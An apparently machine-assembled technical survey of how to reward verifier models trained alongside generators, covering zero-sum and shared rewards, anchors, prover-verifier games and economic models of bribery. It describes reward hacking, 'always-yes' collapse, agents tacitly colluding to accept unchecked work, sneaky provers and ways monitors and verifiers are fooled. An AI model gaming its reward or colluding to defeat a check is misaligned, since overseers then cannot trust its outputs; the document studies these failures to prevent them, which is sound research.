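# Zero-sum versus shared rewards for verifiers trained alongside generators

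## What a verifier can be paid for

Language models produce answers faster than people can check them, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. The model that produces an answer, proof or program is the generator, which some papers call a prover, solver or proposer. The model that judges the output is the verifier. Its verdict may be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a written argument. A verifier that writes arguments is usually called a critic. One model can also fill both roles, using a different prompt for each.

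Generators and verifiers can both improve through reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a rule assigns it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. A generator's reward often comes from a verifier. The verifier may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against tests, or it may be another language model whose weights stay fixed. Co-training means updating the generator and verifier during the same training process. *RL Tango* (2025), a system for mathematical reasoning, alternates between the two, training each for a number of steps before switching to the other.

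A verifier trained alongside a generator needs its own reward. A developer can reward it for catching the generator's mistakes, so that one model gains what the other loses, or reward both models for the same outcome. The choice matters because the models adapt to each other, and both models' rewards can rise while the answers get worse.

### Why train the verifier at all

A fixed verifier is simpler to run and cannot drift, but it accepts some share of wrong answers, known as its false-positive rate. Reinforcement learning rewards those answers exactly as it rewards correct ones, and a stronger generator finds more of them. This failure is called reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team concludes from its work on coding agents that a fixed reward will stop working as the generator grows more capable.

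The team's clearest evidence comes from software repair, where a patch earns a reward if it passes a test suite. The developers had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. Even so, runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all runs. The team then added a monitor that audits the full record of each run and penalises suspicious behaviour, and it extended the monitor's list of suspicious patterns after every training interval. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts, and the comparison run had no monitor at all, so these figures do not isolate the effect of updating the monitor.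 The team also did not use reinforcement learning to update the monitor. It only proposes a loop in which evaluator and generator develop together, as in generative adversarial networks, where an image generator trains against a second network that is trained to detect fakes.

Other experiments compare a frozen verifier with a trained one. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposes test cases likely to break a program. Over three rounds, the share of test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that joint updates raised the single-attempt accuracy of answers on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, to 18.2%, compared with 9.8% when the verifier was frozen.

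Choosing a stronger fixed verifier is an alternative to training one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two fixed verifiers that grade answers against written criteria. The generator's score peaked at training step 200 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini but was still rising at the final checkpoint with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. Researchers also disagree about how much harm false positives do, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts. In one, reinforcement learning tolerates a verifier's errors and any hacking was already present in the base model. In the other, training actively amplifies hacking. The paper's own experiments hold the false-positive rate fixed and vary how many problems share the same wrong-but-accepted answer. This sharing can either suppress or amplify hacking, so the false-positive rate alone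 is a poor guide to how badly a fixed verifier will fail.

### Three rules for the verifier's reward

Write g for the generator's reward on one answer and v for the verifier's. Under a zero-sum reward the verifier gains exactly what the generator loses:

v = −g

Many systems use a constant total instead, with r for the generator and 1 − r for the verifier. Adding a constant to a reward never changes which choice earns the most, so both versions have the same equilibria, i.e. the same pairs of strategies from which neither model gains by changing alone. Under a shared reward the two receive the same payment for a joint result:

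v = g

An accuracy reward disregards what the generator earns and compares the verdict with a known correct label:

v = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

*RL Tango* pays its verifier this way, with an added term for correct formatting.

An accuracy reward needs labels by definition. The zero-sum and shared rules don't specify what g depends on. It may depend only on the verifier's own verdict, or it may depend on an anchor, meaning a source of truth that neither trained model can change, such as an answer key, a test run or a labelled set.

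### One generator, three verifiers

In this example, a generator gets 30% of problems wrong, and three verifiers check its answers. One accepts everything, one rejects everything, and the third is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, the third verifier catches 27 of the 30 wrong ones and raises false alarms on 7 of the 70 correct ones. The table gives each verifier's average reward per answer.

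| What earns the verifier its reward | Always accept | Always reject | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any rejection | 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 1 for each real error flagged | 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| The same, minus 1 per false alarm | 0 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 to both models for any acceptance | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 1 to both models if an accepted answer is correct | 0.70 | 0 | 0.63 |
| The same, with one fresh attempt after a rejection | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
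| 1 for a verdict that matches the label | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Rewarding the verifier for every rejection makes the game zero-sum, up to a constant, if the generator earns 1 for each acceptance. But this reward is useless because it depends only on the verdict, which the verifier controls, so the verifier can earn the maximum by rejecting everything.

Rewarding the verifier only for real errors requires an anchor to establish which errors are real. Even then, a verifier that rejects everything scores slightly higher than the accurate one, because false alarms carry no penalty and the accurate verifier misses 3 of 30 errors. Any penalty for false alarms above about 0.05 puts the accurate verifier ahead, so the penalty need not be as large as 1. In the strictly zero-sum version, however, the generator gains whatever the verifier loses, so it is rewarded for correct answers that look wrong.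 A developer can avoid this by penalizing the verifier without rewarding the generator, but the rule is then no longer exactly zero-sum.

If both models are rewarded for acceptance, they earn the maximum when the verifier approves everything. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure in practice, which they call "always-yes collapse", with a single model in both roles. The model wrote a response to an instruction and then judged it against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it judged satisfied. That share can rise because the responses improve or because the judging becomes more lenient. In their run, the measured reward rose while accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They stabilised the training by adding labelled and replayed examples for the verifying role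 and a penalty on blanket approval.

This is a case of joint drift, in which the generator and verifier change together so that their rewards hold steady or rise while true accuracy stalls or falls. Shared weights make this especially easy because one update can change both the answer and the standard for judging it. Two separate models could drift in the same way if both were rewarded when the verifier accepted an answer.

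An anchor removes that incentive while keeping the rewards shared. Suppose both models receive a reward of 1 when the verifier accepts an answer and the answer key confirms it. Approving a wrong answer is then neither rewarded nor penalized. The accurate verifier still scores lower than one that accepts everything, 0.63 against 0.70, because it rejects 7 correct answers and gets no reward for rejecting wrong ones.

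Checking raises the shared reward if each rejection triggers one new attempt, which goes through unchecked. The accurate verifier rejects 34 answers in 100, and 70% of the new attempts succeed, so the pair's average reward is 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.70, or about 0.87. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the generator always fails on the same problems, retries recover only the 7 correct answers that were wrongly rejected, and the average falls to 0.70, the same as accepting every answer. How strongly a shared reward encourages checking therefore depends on what happens after a rejection, which is a feature of the whole system and not of the verifier.

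The accuracy reward separates the three verifiers without any such help, but it depends on the generator's error rate, e. Always accepting earns 1 − e and always rejecting earns e, while the accurate verifier earns 0.90 at any error rate. When e is below 10%, always accepting earns more than this verifier's real but imperfect judgement, and when e is above 90%, always rejecting does. The second case came up in *RL Tango*, where most answers were wrong early in training and the verifier quickly collapsed to calling every answer incorrect. *RL Tango* fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of answer, correct or incorrect, was rarer.

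### Cooperation without an agreement

The generator's rising competence can also produce what looks like tacit cooperation, in which two models settle, without explicit agreement, on behaviour that rewards both and defeats the check. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) analyses a game in which this happens. In each of ten episodes, two language-model agents solve separate tasks and then check each other's work. An agent may accept its peer's work only after receiving the complete log of how the peer did it. In the restricted version, messages are too short to carry the log, so the only permitted verdict is rejection. After each episode, both agents see a joint score, which includes 10 points for each verdict that matched the truth about the work.

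Let p be the probability that the peer is right. An agent with no evidence earns 10p on average by accepting and 10(1 − p) by rejecting, so accepting without checking earns more whenever p exceeds one half. The base model solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting would earn about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. A penalty for accepting wrong work could correct this, but the penalty needed grows with p. In Luo and colleagues' version, a verdict earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and accepting wrong work loses a further λ. Rejecting without evidence then earns more than accepting only if λ exceeds (4p − 2)/(1 − p). This threshold is about 2.7 for a peer with the 70% success rate of the generator above and about 11 for the agents in the game, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

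In the base model, both agents accepted without the required log in 65.0% of episodes. Explaining this result does not require assuming an intent to deceive. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but they recorded in memory that rejections kept being marked wrong and concluded that the rule should be relaxed. The game is harsher than most co-training, where a verifier can normally at least read the answer, but the incentive is the same wherever a verifier can predict the label without checking.

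Tacit cooperation is possible even when both rewards are tied to an answer key. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them. The model maximises the sum of two rewards, one for programs that pass the tests and one for scores that match the test results. *V1* warns that the two roles can "collude". If the verifying role trains on pairs of wrong programs, the generating role may start giving empty answers, which are easy to mark as wrong. On a problem that the model has almost no chance of solving, it gives up almost nothing on the first reward by submitting an empty answer, and it secures the second. The remedy was to train the verifying role only on pairs with at least one correct program. The summed objective matters because a generator with separate weights and no reward for the verifier's accuracy would gain nothing from making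 verification easy.

### Opposition and anchoring are separate questions

These arrangements have to be judged on two separate questions: whether the verifier's and generator's rewards are opposed, and whether an anchor outside the pair determines those rewards. In the table, the zero-sum reward for any rejection fails as completely as the shared reward for any acceptance, because in both cases there is no such anchor. The table therefore does not support the view that adversarial arrangements keep the verifier honest and cooperative ones corrupt it.

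*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves why the second question cannot be skipped. The paper considers a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones, and compares the case where everything it accepts is correct with the case where some of it is wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both cases, so the prompts, sampled answers, rewards and weight updates have the same distribution. Any alarm computed from that record therefore goes off equally often whether or not the verifier accepts wrong answers, and no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

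The proof concerns a fixed verifier, but the reasoning extends to a co-trained one whose only feedback is its own verdicts, because nothing in that training loop depends on which answers are true. Training this way therefore can't guarantee correct answers. The generator and verifier may still do well for a while, because pretraining provides a good deal of information about which answers are right.

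A small experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that a model can earn nearly full reward while almost all its answers are wrong. They trained a language model on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When the researchers revealed the true label for a quarter of the accepted answers and used it to correct the updates, 95.2% of answers were correct. They had designed the task to be exploitable and had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included copied hints, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about ordinary training, and the recovery from partial labels is the more useful result.

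The requirement is more pressing in co-training, which by design lets the generator influence the verifier. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a proposal for robots that learn from their own verified runs, requires the verifier to be independent of the model that chooses the actions. It argues that a verifier open to that model's influence would end up confirming the model's errors. It also requires any change to the verifier to pass a separate test suite first. A co-trained verifier can't be fully independent of its generator, so the anchor has to be the independent part.

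*RLAC* includes a rare test of opposed rewards without accurate validation. Normally, its critic receives a reward of 1 and its generator 0 when an outside validator confirms the error the critic proposed, and the reverse otherwise. In a biography-writing task, random labels replaced the validator's findings. The rewards remained exactly opposed, but the generator's factual precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. With the real validator, it reached 0.817.

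An anchor doesn't have to reveal the right answer. *PROVE* fixed the problem with a training reward that depends on evidence. Accepting without the log scores −1, rejecting without it scores 0, and a correct verdict with the log scores 1. A simple text comparison, which neither agent can alter, determines whether the log arrived. Training on this reward cut joint unsupported acceptance from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%.

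Many systems described as adversarial combine shared and opposed rewards, in varying proportions. Suppose the generator earns 1 whenever the verifier accepts an answer, and the verifier is rewarded for accuracy. Both gain when a correct answer is accepted, but when a wrong one is accepted, the generator gains and the verifier loses. With the 30% error rate used above, their rewards agree on 70 answers out of 100 and conflict on the other 30. At an error rate of 5%, they conflict on only 5. Prover-verifier training, in which a generator tries to convince a verifier that learns from labelled answers, combines shared and opposed rewards in this way. In debate, the two opposed models argue before a third, the judge, whose weights usually stay frozen. *RL Tango* rewards its generator using both the answer key and the verifier's marks on each step of the solution, while its verifier earns nothing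 from the generator's failures.

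## What equilibrium theory says about opposed and shared rewards

Opposed rewards have one clear theoretical advantage, which is that they leave the two models nothing to bargain over. Suppose the generator's reward g and the verifier's reward v always add up to a constant c, and compare any two ways the pair could behave, A and B:

g(A) + v(A) = c = g(B) + v(B)

g(B) − g(A) = −[v(B) − v(A)]

In a zero-sum game, the generator's and verifier's rewards always add up to the same constant. Any gain for the generator is therefore an equal loss for the verifier, and no joint change of behaviour can benefit both. This also holds when the players randomise, because their expected rewards add up to the same constant.

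Each player also gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a constant-sum game, so the pair cannot settle into one that is better for both. Let (a, b) and (a′, b′) be two equilibria, with the generator's strategy written first. In the first, the generator cannot gain by switching to a′, so g(a, b) ≥ g(a′, b). In the second, the verifier cannot gain by switching to b, and since its gains are the generator's losses, g(a′, b) ≥ g(a′, b′). Together these give g(a, b) ≥ g(a′, b′), and swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse. The generator's payoff is therefore the same in both, and so is the verifier's, because the two payoffs have a constant sum.

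Neither result concerns truth, so the proof doesn't rule out a joint change that lowers accuracy while leaving both rewards unchanged. Opposed rewards remove an incentive for mutual approval, but the incentive for accuracy has to come from the anchor, as the *RLAC* run with random labels showed.

### When the sum stops being constant

The proof applies to the whole reward, including the penalties that developers often add. Suppose a generator and a critic argue before a judge, each wins half the time, and each loses 0.1 for writing at length. Each earns 0.4 on average if both write at length and 0.5 if both write briefly. Both gain from saying less, even if the judge then has too little information to decide well. A hard limit on length doesn't have this effect, because it removes options without changing any reward. A developer who wants a penalty can keep the total constant by giving the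 points each model loses to its opponent.

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly includes another such term, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output probabilities. Each model has its own penalty, so the total varies. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) analyses a verifier that decides whether to intervene and a generator that then keeps or revises its answer. Without the KL penalty, the verifier's best action is the one with the higher reward. When the penalty is included, the paper's equilibrium theorem needs an extra condition on it to rule out the inferior actions.

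Memory can also let both models gain over a series of zero-sum rounds if they value future rewards differently. Suppose the verifier values the next round as much as this one, while the generator values it half as much. If the verifier gives up 0.75 now in exchange for 1 in the next round, it gains 0.25 overall. The generator gains 0.75 now and loses 1 in the next round, which it values at 0.5, so it also gains 0.25. Training that rewards each episode separately gives the models no reason to make this trade, but agents that carry memories and goals across episodes could make it.

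If a judge always divides a fixed total between two models, the sum of their rewards stays constant even when the judge is fooled, but a model can then win without being right. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) point out in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* that one side must win a zero-sum contest, so theorists who use such contests to find the truth have to assume that at least one side can be trusted to tell it. If both models argue badly, one of them still wins. The sum stops being constant only when separate checks reward the two models, such as a test suite for the generator and a judge for the verifier, because an answer that exploits both checks can then earn rewards for both models.

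### Several equilibria under a shared reward

With a shared reward, by contrast, the models' rewards never conflict, but the models can settle into an equilibrium that is worse for both. Suppose the generator can write full derivations, which are right 90% of the time, or short confident answers, which are right 70% of the time. The verifier accepts only one of these formats. Both models earn 1 when the verifier accepts an answer and the answer key confirms it. Each cell gives each model's average reward.

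| | Verifier accepts only derivations | Verifier accepts only short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generator writes derivations | 0.90 | 0 |
| Generator writes short answers | 0 | 0.70 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are both equilibria. A pair that has settled on short answers would earn more if both models switched to derivations, but whichever model switches first drops from 0.70 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each model chooses the derivation format 43.75% of the time and the pair earns only 0.39.

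This happens even with an answer key. Without one, if both models earn 1 for any acceptance, the two good-looking cells both become 1.00, so the reward no longer ranks one above the other.

*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) proves that a game with shared rewards can have many equilibria. In its basic game, a generator is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, the verifier guesses which, and both earn 1 if the guess matches the instruction. A pair that consistently swaps the two labels earns as much as an honest pair. In a second version, both players rank n candidate answers and earn 1 if their rankings agree. Any ranking is an equilibrium if both players give it, so there are n! equilibria, which is 24 for four candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten. Zhang and colleagues call an equilibrium collusion if it is unrelated to the instruction.

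The remedy is to start both players from the language model's existing probability estimates and penalise departures from those estimates. The method adjusts only the probabilities on candidate answers, not the model's weights. How well it works depends on how good the initial estimates were, so the shared payoff is selecting among answers the model already partly knew.

### Circling and settling

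Equilibria are resting points, and training need not reach them. The standard example is the function f = xy, where one player adjusts x to raise f and the other adjusts y to lower it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients continuously,

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x

then the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0. The players circle forever at the distance where they started.

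Real training moves in discrete steps, and simultaneous updates then push the players away from equilibrium. With step size η, each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η², so at η = 0.1 the distance doubles after about 140 steps. If the players take turns updating instead, the path stays bounded but still doesn't converge.

If co-training circled, the generator would exploit one weakness until the verifier learned to catch it, move to a second, and return to the first once the verifier no longer caught it. The verifier's quality would then depend on when training stopped. In the xy game, the average position over a full lap is the equilibrium, which is a reason to train each model against earlier versions of its opponent as well as the latest. With large networks, averaging is not guaranteed to give the equilibrium.

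A penalty that pulls each player back towards zero at rate λ also helps. In continuous time, it makes the distance from equilibrium shrink steadily. With steps of 0.1, the distance shrinks for moderate λ above about 0.05. But because the penalty applies to each player separately, their rewards no longer add up to a constant. A developer may therefore have to give up some of the theoretical protection against joint gains to get training to settle at all.

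With a shared payoff f, by contrast, both players climb the same function, so f rises at the rate (∂f/∂x)² + (∂f/∂y)², which is never negative. If the reward is bounded, the climb normally ends at a flat point. In the table above, let p be the probability that the generator writes derivations and q the probability that the verifier demands them. The generator's gradient is 1.6q − 0.7 and the verifier's is 1.6p − 0.7. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the pair climbs to the 0.90 cell, but if both start at 0.4, it climbs to the 0.70 cell and stays there. The reward rises smoothly in both runs. This kind of trap, called interlocking, appeared in early experiments with small cooperating networks.

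### The prover-verifier game

The best-developed theory of co-trained verifiers uses neither a pure zero-sum reward nor a pure shared one. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, consider questions with a yes-or-no answer. The prover sees the question and sends a message. The verifier, a weaker network, sees the question and the message and gives a probability p that the answer is yes. It trains on correct labels. The prover always tries to get a yes, whatever the truth:

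Prover's loss: −log p

Verifier's loss: −log p if the true answer is yes, −log(1 − p) if it is no

The two losses are identical when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. Even when they conflict, they don't add up to a constant, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum.

Anil and colleagues want a verifier with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier to answer yes when yes is correct. Soundness means that no prover, including any that training never produced, can convince it to answer yes when the correct answer is no.

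Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order of moves. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first to the strategy that is best for it, given that the other will respond as well as it can. A strategy here is a network's weights. The problem instance can also appear before, between or after the players' choices, which makes eight possible orders that fall into four groups.

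| Order | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound verifier? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before seeing the problem | Yes | Nothing |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | No, though a complete and sound pair is an equilibrium | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then the problem appears | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
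| Verifier sees the problem before choosing | No | The verifier just outputs the answer |

In the proof for the first row, a verifier that commits first must expect the prover to find any flaw. If the verifier is unsound, some prover will fool it, and if it is incomplete, it will fail to accept some input whose correct answer is yes. Both kinds of error give it a loss above zero. A complete and sound verifier has zero loss, so a rational verifier switches to it. The proof assumes that the network can represent such a verifier.

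In the second row, neither player can escape a bad equilibrium alone. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing from writing useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier is right to ignore them. The same problem appears in the shared-reward table, and it arises here because the game is partly cooperative.

In the third row, the prover's incentive to hide the truth comes from the logarithmic loss. The prover commits to a strategy first, and the verifier adapts to it. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier becomes certain whenever the correct answer is no, and the prover's loss in those cases is infinite. If the messages carry no information and the two answers are equally common, the verifier can do no better than p = 0.5, and the prover's loss is only −log 0.5. The prover therefore does better by sending noise. Under a plain reward equal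 to p, it would average 0.5 either way and have no reason to prefer noise.

The fourth row describes a verifier that tailors its strategy to a single known problem, so it can answer correctly without learning any method of checking.

The experiments were small. In the first, the prover sees one bit and has 16 possible messages. One message can only accompany a 0, another can only accompany a 1, and the rest prove nothing. The verifier sees only the message. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it twice, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true yes and rejected every false one. A verifier trained with a fully collaborative prover, whose target was always the correct label, also accepted every true yes, but it rejected none of the false ones. (The tables label this last figure precision, but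 the captions also call it specificity, the share of no-cases rejected, and only that reading fits with perfect recall on balanced data.)

The second task used 10-by-10 images, each containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could inspect only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The frozen verifier scored 1.0 against a retrained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages, compared with 0 for the collaborative version. When the plus had the wrong colour, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

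This is direct evidence that a shared reward, even one anchored to correct labels, can leave a verifier defenceless. But it is evidence about robustness, since the collaborative prover had no reason to deceive during training and the verifier's failure appeared only once the researchers changed the prover's goal. For the image task, they also reported the best of four random seeds, at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Some fluctuation is expected when learners are partly opposed, but it means that the headline score comes from a favourable seed and checkpoint.

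The training also didn't match the theory. If the goal is an equilibrium in which the verifier leads, the prover should learn faster than the verifier, so that the verifier always faces something close to a best response. But in the first experiment, the verifier made five updates for every one the prover made. Anil and colleagues looked instead for ordinary equilibria, which are easier to compute, and used the attacks on the frozen verifier to check whether they had found a good one.

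Later work changes the set of players. Kirchner and colleagues applied a game to language models in 2024 in which a helpful prover argues for correct answers and a "sneaky" prover argues for wrong ones. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) exactly solves a simplified, related game, in which a helpful and a sneaky searcher supply evidence to a verifier that must answer or abstain. How much evidence the verifier demands at equilibrium depends on two reward weights, one for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient and one for answering when it is sufficient but hard. The sneaky searcher exposes the verifier to bad evidence, but the designer still controls how strict the verifier becomes by setting these weights.

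### Worst cases and longer conversations

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the guarantee in the first row requires a verifier that is never fooled. Interactive proofs usually allow a small chance of error. Without it, they can check only problems in NP, where every correct "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The paper gives a four-input example in which, once errors are allowed, being a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

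A verifier that minimises its average loss will let a prover fool it on rare inputs if this lowers its loss on common ones. If a prover can fool it completely on one input in a thousand, the verifier is unsound, even though its average error rises by only 0.001.

Their solution replaces the average with the worst case. Let C be the highest error probability on any input whose true answer is yes, and S the highest on any input whose true answer is no. The losses become:

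Prover: C − S

Verifier: C + S

Both still want C low, but they disagree about S. Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They prove that a pair is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading exactly when it forms a valid proof system, meaning that its two error bounds sum to less than 1. In principle, questioning extends the method from NP to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time.

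Training on a worst case is hard because nobody knows which input is the worst. Training on average loss is enough if the problem is sufficiently regular. Otherwise, a third player can search for the inputs on which the prover and verifier do worst, provided someone can label them. It is also hard to compute the update for the verifier, which is the leader in this game, because the update depends on how the prover would respond to a change in the verifier's weights. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large prover, and an approximation that takes less compute may fail to converge. Presenting the work at a conference in 2025, Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledged that these equilibria are difficult to reach and that training algorithms still need much improvement.

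Their first experiment tested whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. Verifiers that could question a single prover became nearly perfect. Neither the single-message protocol from Anil and colleagues nor debate produced any improvement. The single-message protocol failed because its verifier cannot ask questions, which rules out the easy test of picking a point in one graph and asking the prover for its match in the other.

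The second experiment used Python programs, half of them with a subtle bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted. The typical bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o served as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning on their own successful transcripts. Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the two questioning protocols did best, with gains of around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer such items than the verifier trained alone, and questioning two separate provers had the fewest.

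These gains are encouraging for interaction, but they provide little evidence about opposed versus shared rewards, since no protocol used a fully shared one. The training also didn't use worst-case losses or the leader's update, so it doesn't test the theorem directly. A side result about labels is more relevant. The lone verifier and the debate verifier started out rejecting too much, and fine-tuning only on transcripts with correct verdicts made this worse. Replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true label largely fixed the problem, which the structure of the game again did not. It also raised the lone verifier's accuracy considerably and improved every protocol's worst-case score.

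Other researchers approximate the equilibrium by restarting each round of training from the base models. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and others translate its solution into a form the verifier can check. The translators and verifier use separate halves of the data. Restarting should make it harder for a private convention between the translators and the verifier to survive from round to round, although a new one can form each time.

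### Bounties and bribes

Economists studied a similar problem in law enforcement decades earlier. Suppose a supervisor catches an agent who will lose L if reported. The agent will pay up to L for silence, and a supervisor who earns a bounty b for reporting will accept only a bribe larger than b. They can agree on a bribe exactly when b < L, so a bounty of at least L deters bribery. A zero-sum reward sets b = L, because the verifier gains exactly what the generator loses from a rejection.

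Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private enforcers keep the fine that a convicted offender pays and requiring them to reimburse the defendant's legal expenses if they lose the case.

A smaller bounty can also be enough to deter cheating, even when both provers could profit from a bribe. Chen and colleagues describe a game in which a first prover says whether a map-like graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. It earns $1 for admitting that no such colouring exists, or $2 for submitting one that stands. A second prover earns $1 for agreeing with the colouring, $2 for pointing to a real clash and nothing for a failed accusation. Exposing a false colouring brings the second prover an extra $1 and costs the first $2, so once the first prover has submitted a false colouring, both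 would gain if it paid the second $1.50 to agree. But the first prover would then keep only 50 cents, less than the $1 it would have earned by admitting that no colouring exists.

The serious objection to bounties is that they reward false accusations. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, put both dangers into formulas. Let f be the offender's fine, q the chance that the authorities discover a bribe, and F the combined fines on both parties for bribery. A reward deters bribery if it is at least

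f − qF

If the authorities discover a false accusation with probability s and then fine the enforcer k, framing an innocent person pays whenever the reward exceeds

sk/(1 − s)

Suppose every individual fine is $10,000 and the authorities discover a tenth of all bribes and false accusations. Deterring bribes then requires a reward of $8,000, but framing becomes profitable once the reward exceeds about $1,111. A full zero-sum bounty of $10,000 would deter framing only if the authorities caught at least half of all false accusations. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be high, to deter bribes, or low, to deter framing, depending on the circumstances.

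False accusations hurt the innocent and also weaken the incentive to obey the law. If offenders face an expected fine of $1,000 and innocent people face one of $200, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. Similarly, a generator's incentive to answer correctly comes from the difference between the rejection rates for wrong and right answers. That difference is 80 percentage points for the 90%-accurate verifier in the earlier example, while it is zero for a verifier that rejects everything.

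Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, go further and argue that it can be best to tolerate some bribery, but never extortion, where a supervisor demands money from someone who has done nothing wrong. A bribe works as a kind of fine because the people who pay it broke the rules, whereas extortion punishes good behaviour.

Khalil and colleagues also answer the objection: the dilemma depends on whether evidence can be forged. A police officer, for example, may be able to lose a drunk driver's blood sample but not fabricate one. When evidence is hard, meaning it can be hidden but not forged, they find that the threat of extortion isn't credible and that the principal should deter bribery. The dilemma arises when the supervisor and agent can forge evidence together, because the extra reward needed to prevent this makes extortion worthwhile.

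For a verifier, hard evidence could be an input that crashes a program, or two connected points of the same colour in a graph colouring. Anyone can easily check such evidence, so a verifier that must produce it to earn a reward cannot be rewarded for rejecting a correct answer. Soft evidence includes a bare verdict of "incorrect" or a persuasive paragraph about a supposed flaw in an essay. The case for a zero-sum bounty is therefore strongest in code and formal mathematics and weakest in open-ended writing, where a dishonest critic can always find something to criticise.

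### Where the analogy with networks stops

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that preceded his 1986 article, Tirole (1985) argues that a supervisor and an agent can form a coalition only if they can make covert transfers. In his example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. A flat wage is enough if the owner can see every payment, since the engineer then has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer underreports the faults, and the owner gains nothing by hiring the engineer.

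Two networks in training can't pay each other. The closest they can come is trading favours over time, which requires some memory or a channel for messages. The agents in the game that Luo and colleagues studied had both, since they exchanged messages for five rounds in each episode and carried private reflections into the next. A verifier that scores one answer at a time has neither, so it could not agree on a bribe with the generator, and its bounty does not need to be large enough to outbid one.

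Tirole's flat wage also fails for networks. A person on a fixed salary may report honestly because they gain nothing by lying, but a network whose reward never varies gets no training signal and doesn't learn to check. His other solution transfers better. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk and takes the whole financial outcome, leaving the owner a fixed sum, the coalition problem disappears because the supervisor bears the cost of the agent's bad work. The equivalent for networks is a verifier whose reward rises with the true quality of the result, which doesn't require the verifier's and generator's rewards to be opposed.

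More fundamentally, bribery involves foresight, because two people compare the deal with the alternative and agree to it. Gradient training adjusts each network a little at a time in whatever direction currently raises its reward, so a pair can drift into mutual approval without any agreement. The pair can also miss a higher-reward arrangement that would require both networks to change at once. If the two roles share weights, a zero-sum scheme must credit each role separately, because a single model that maximises the sum of their rewards has nothing to learn when that sum is constant.

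Equilibrium arguments also assume that players find their best responses. A trained prover learns only the tricks it comes across in training, so a verifier that withstands it may still be fooled by a stronger prover. The bounty has a related problem, because it rewards finding errors but not the effort of looking for them. Inspection games address this problem, which grows as the generator's errors become rarer.

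## Whether a verifier keeps checking as the generator improves

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to language models, with a "solver" as the generator and an "auditor" as the verifier.
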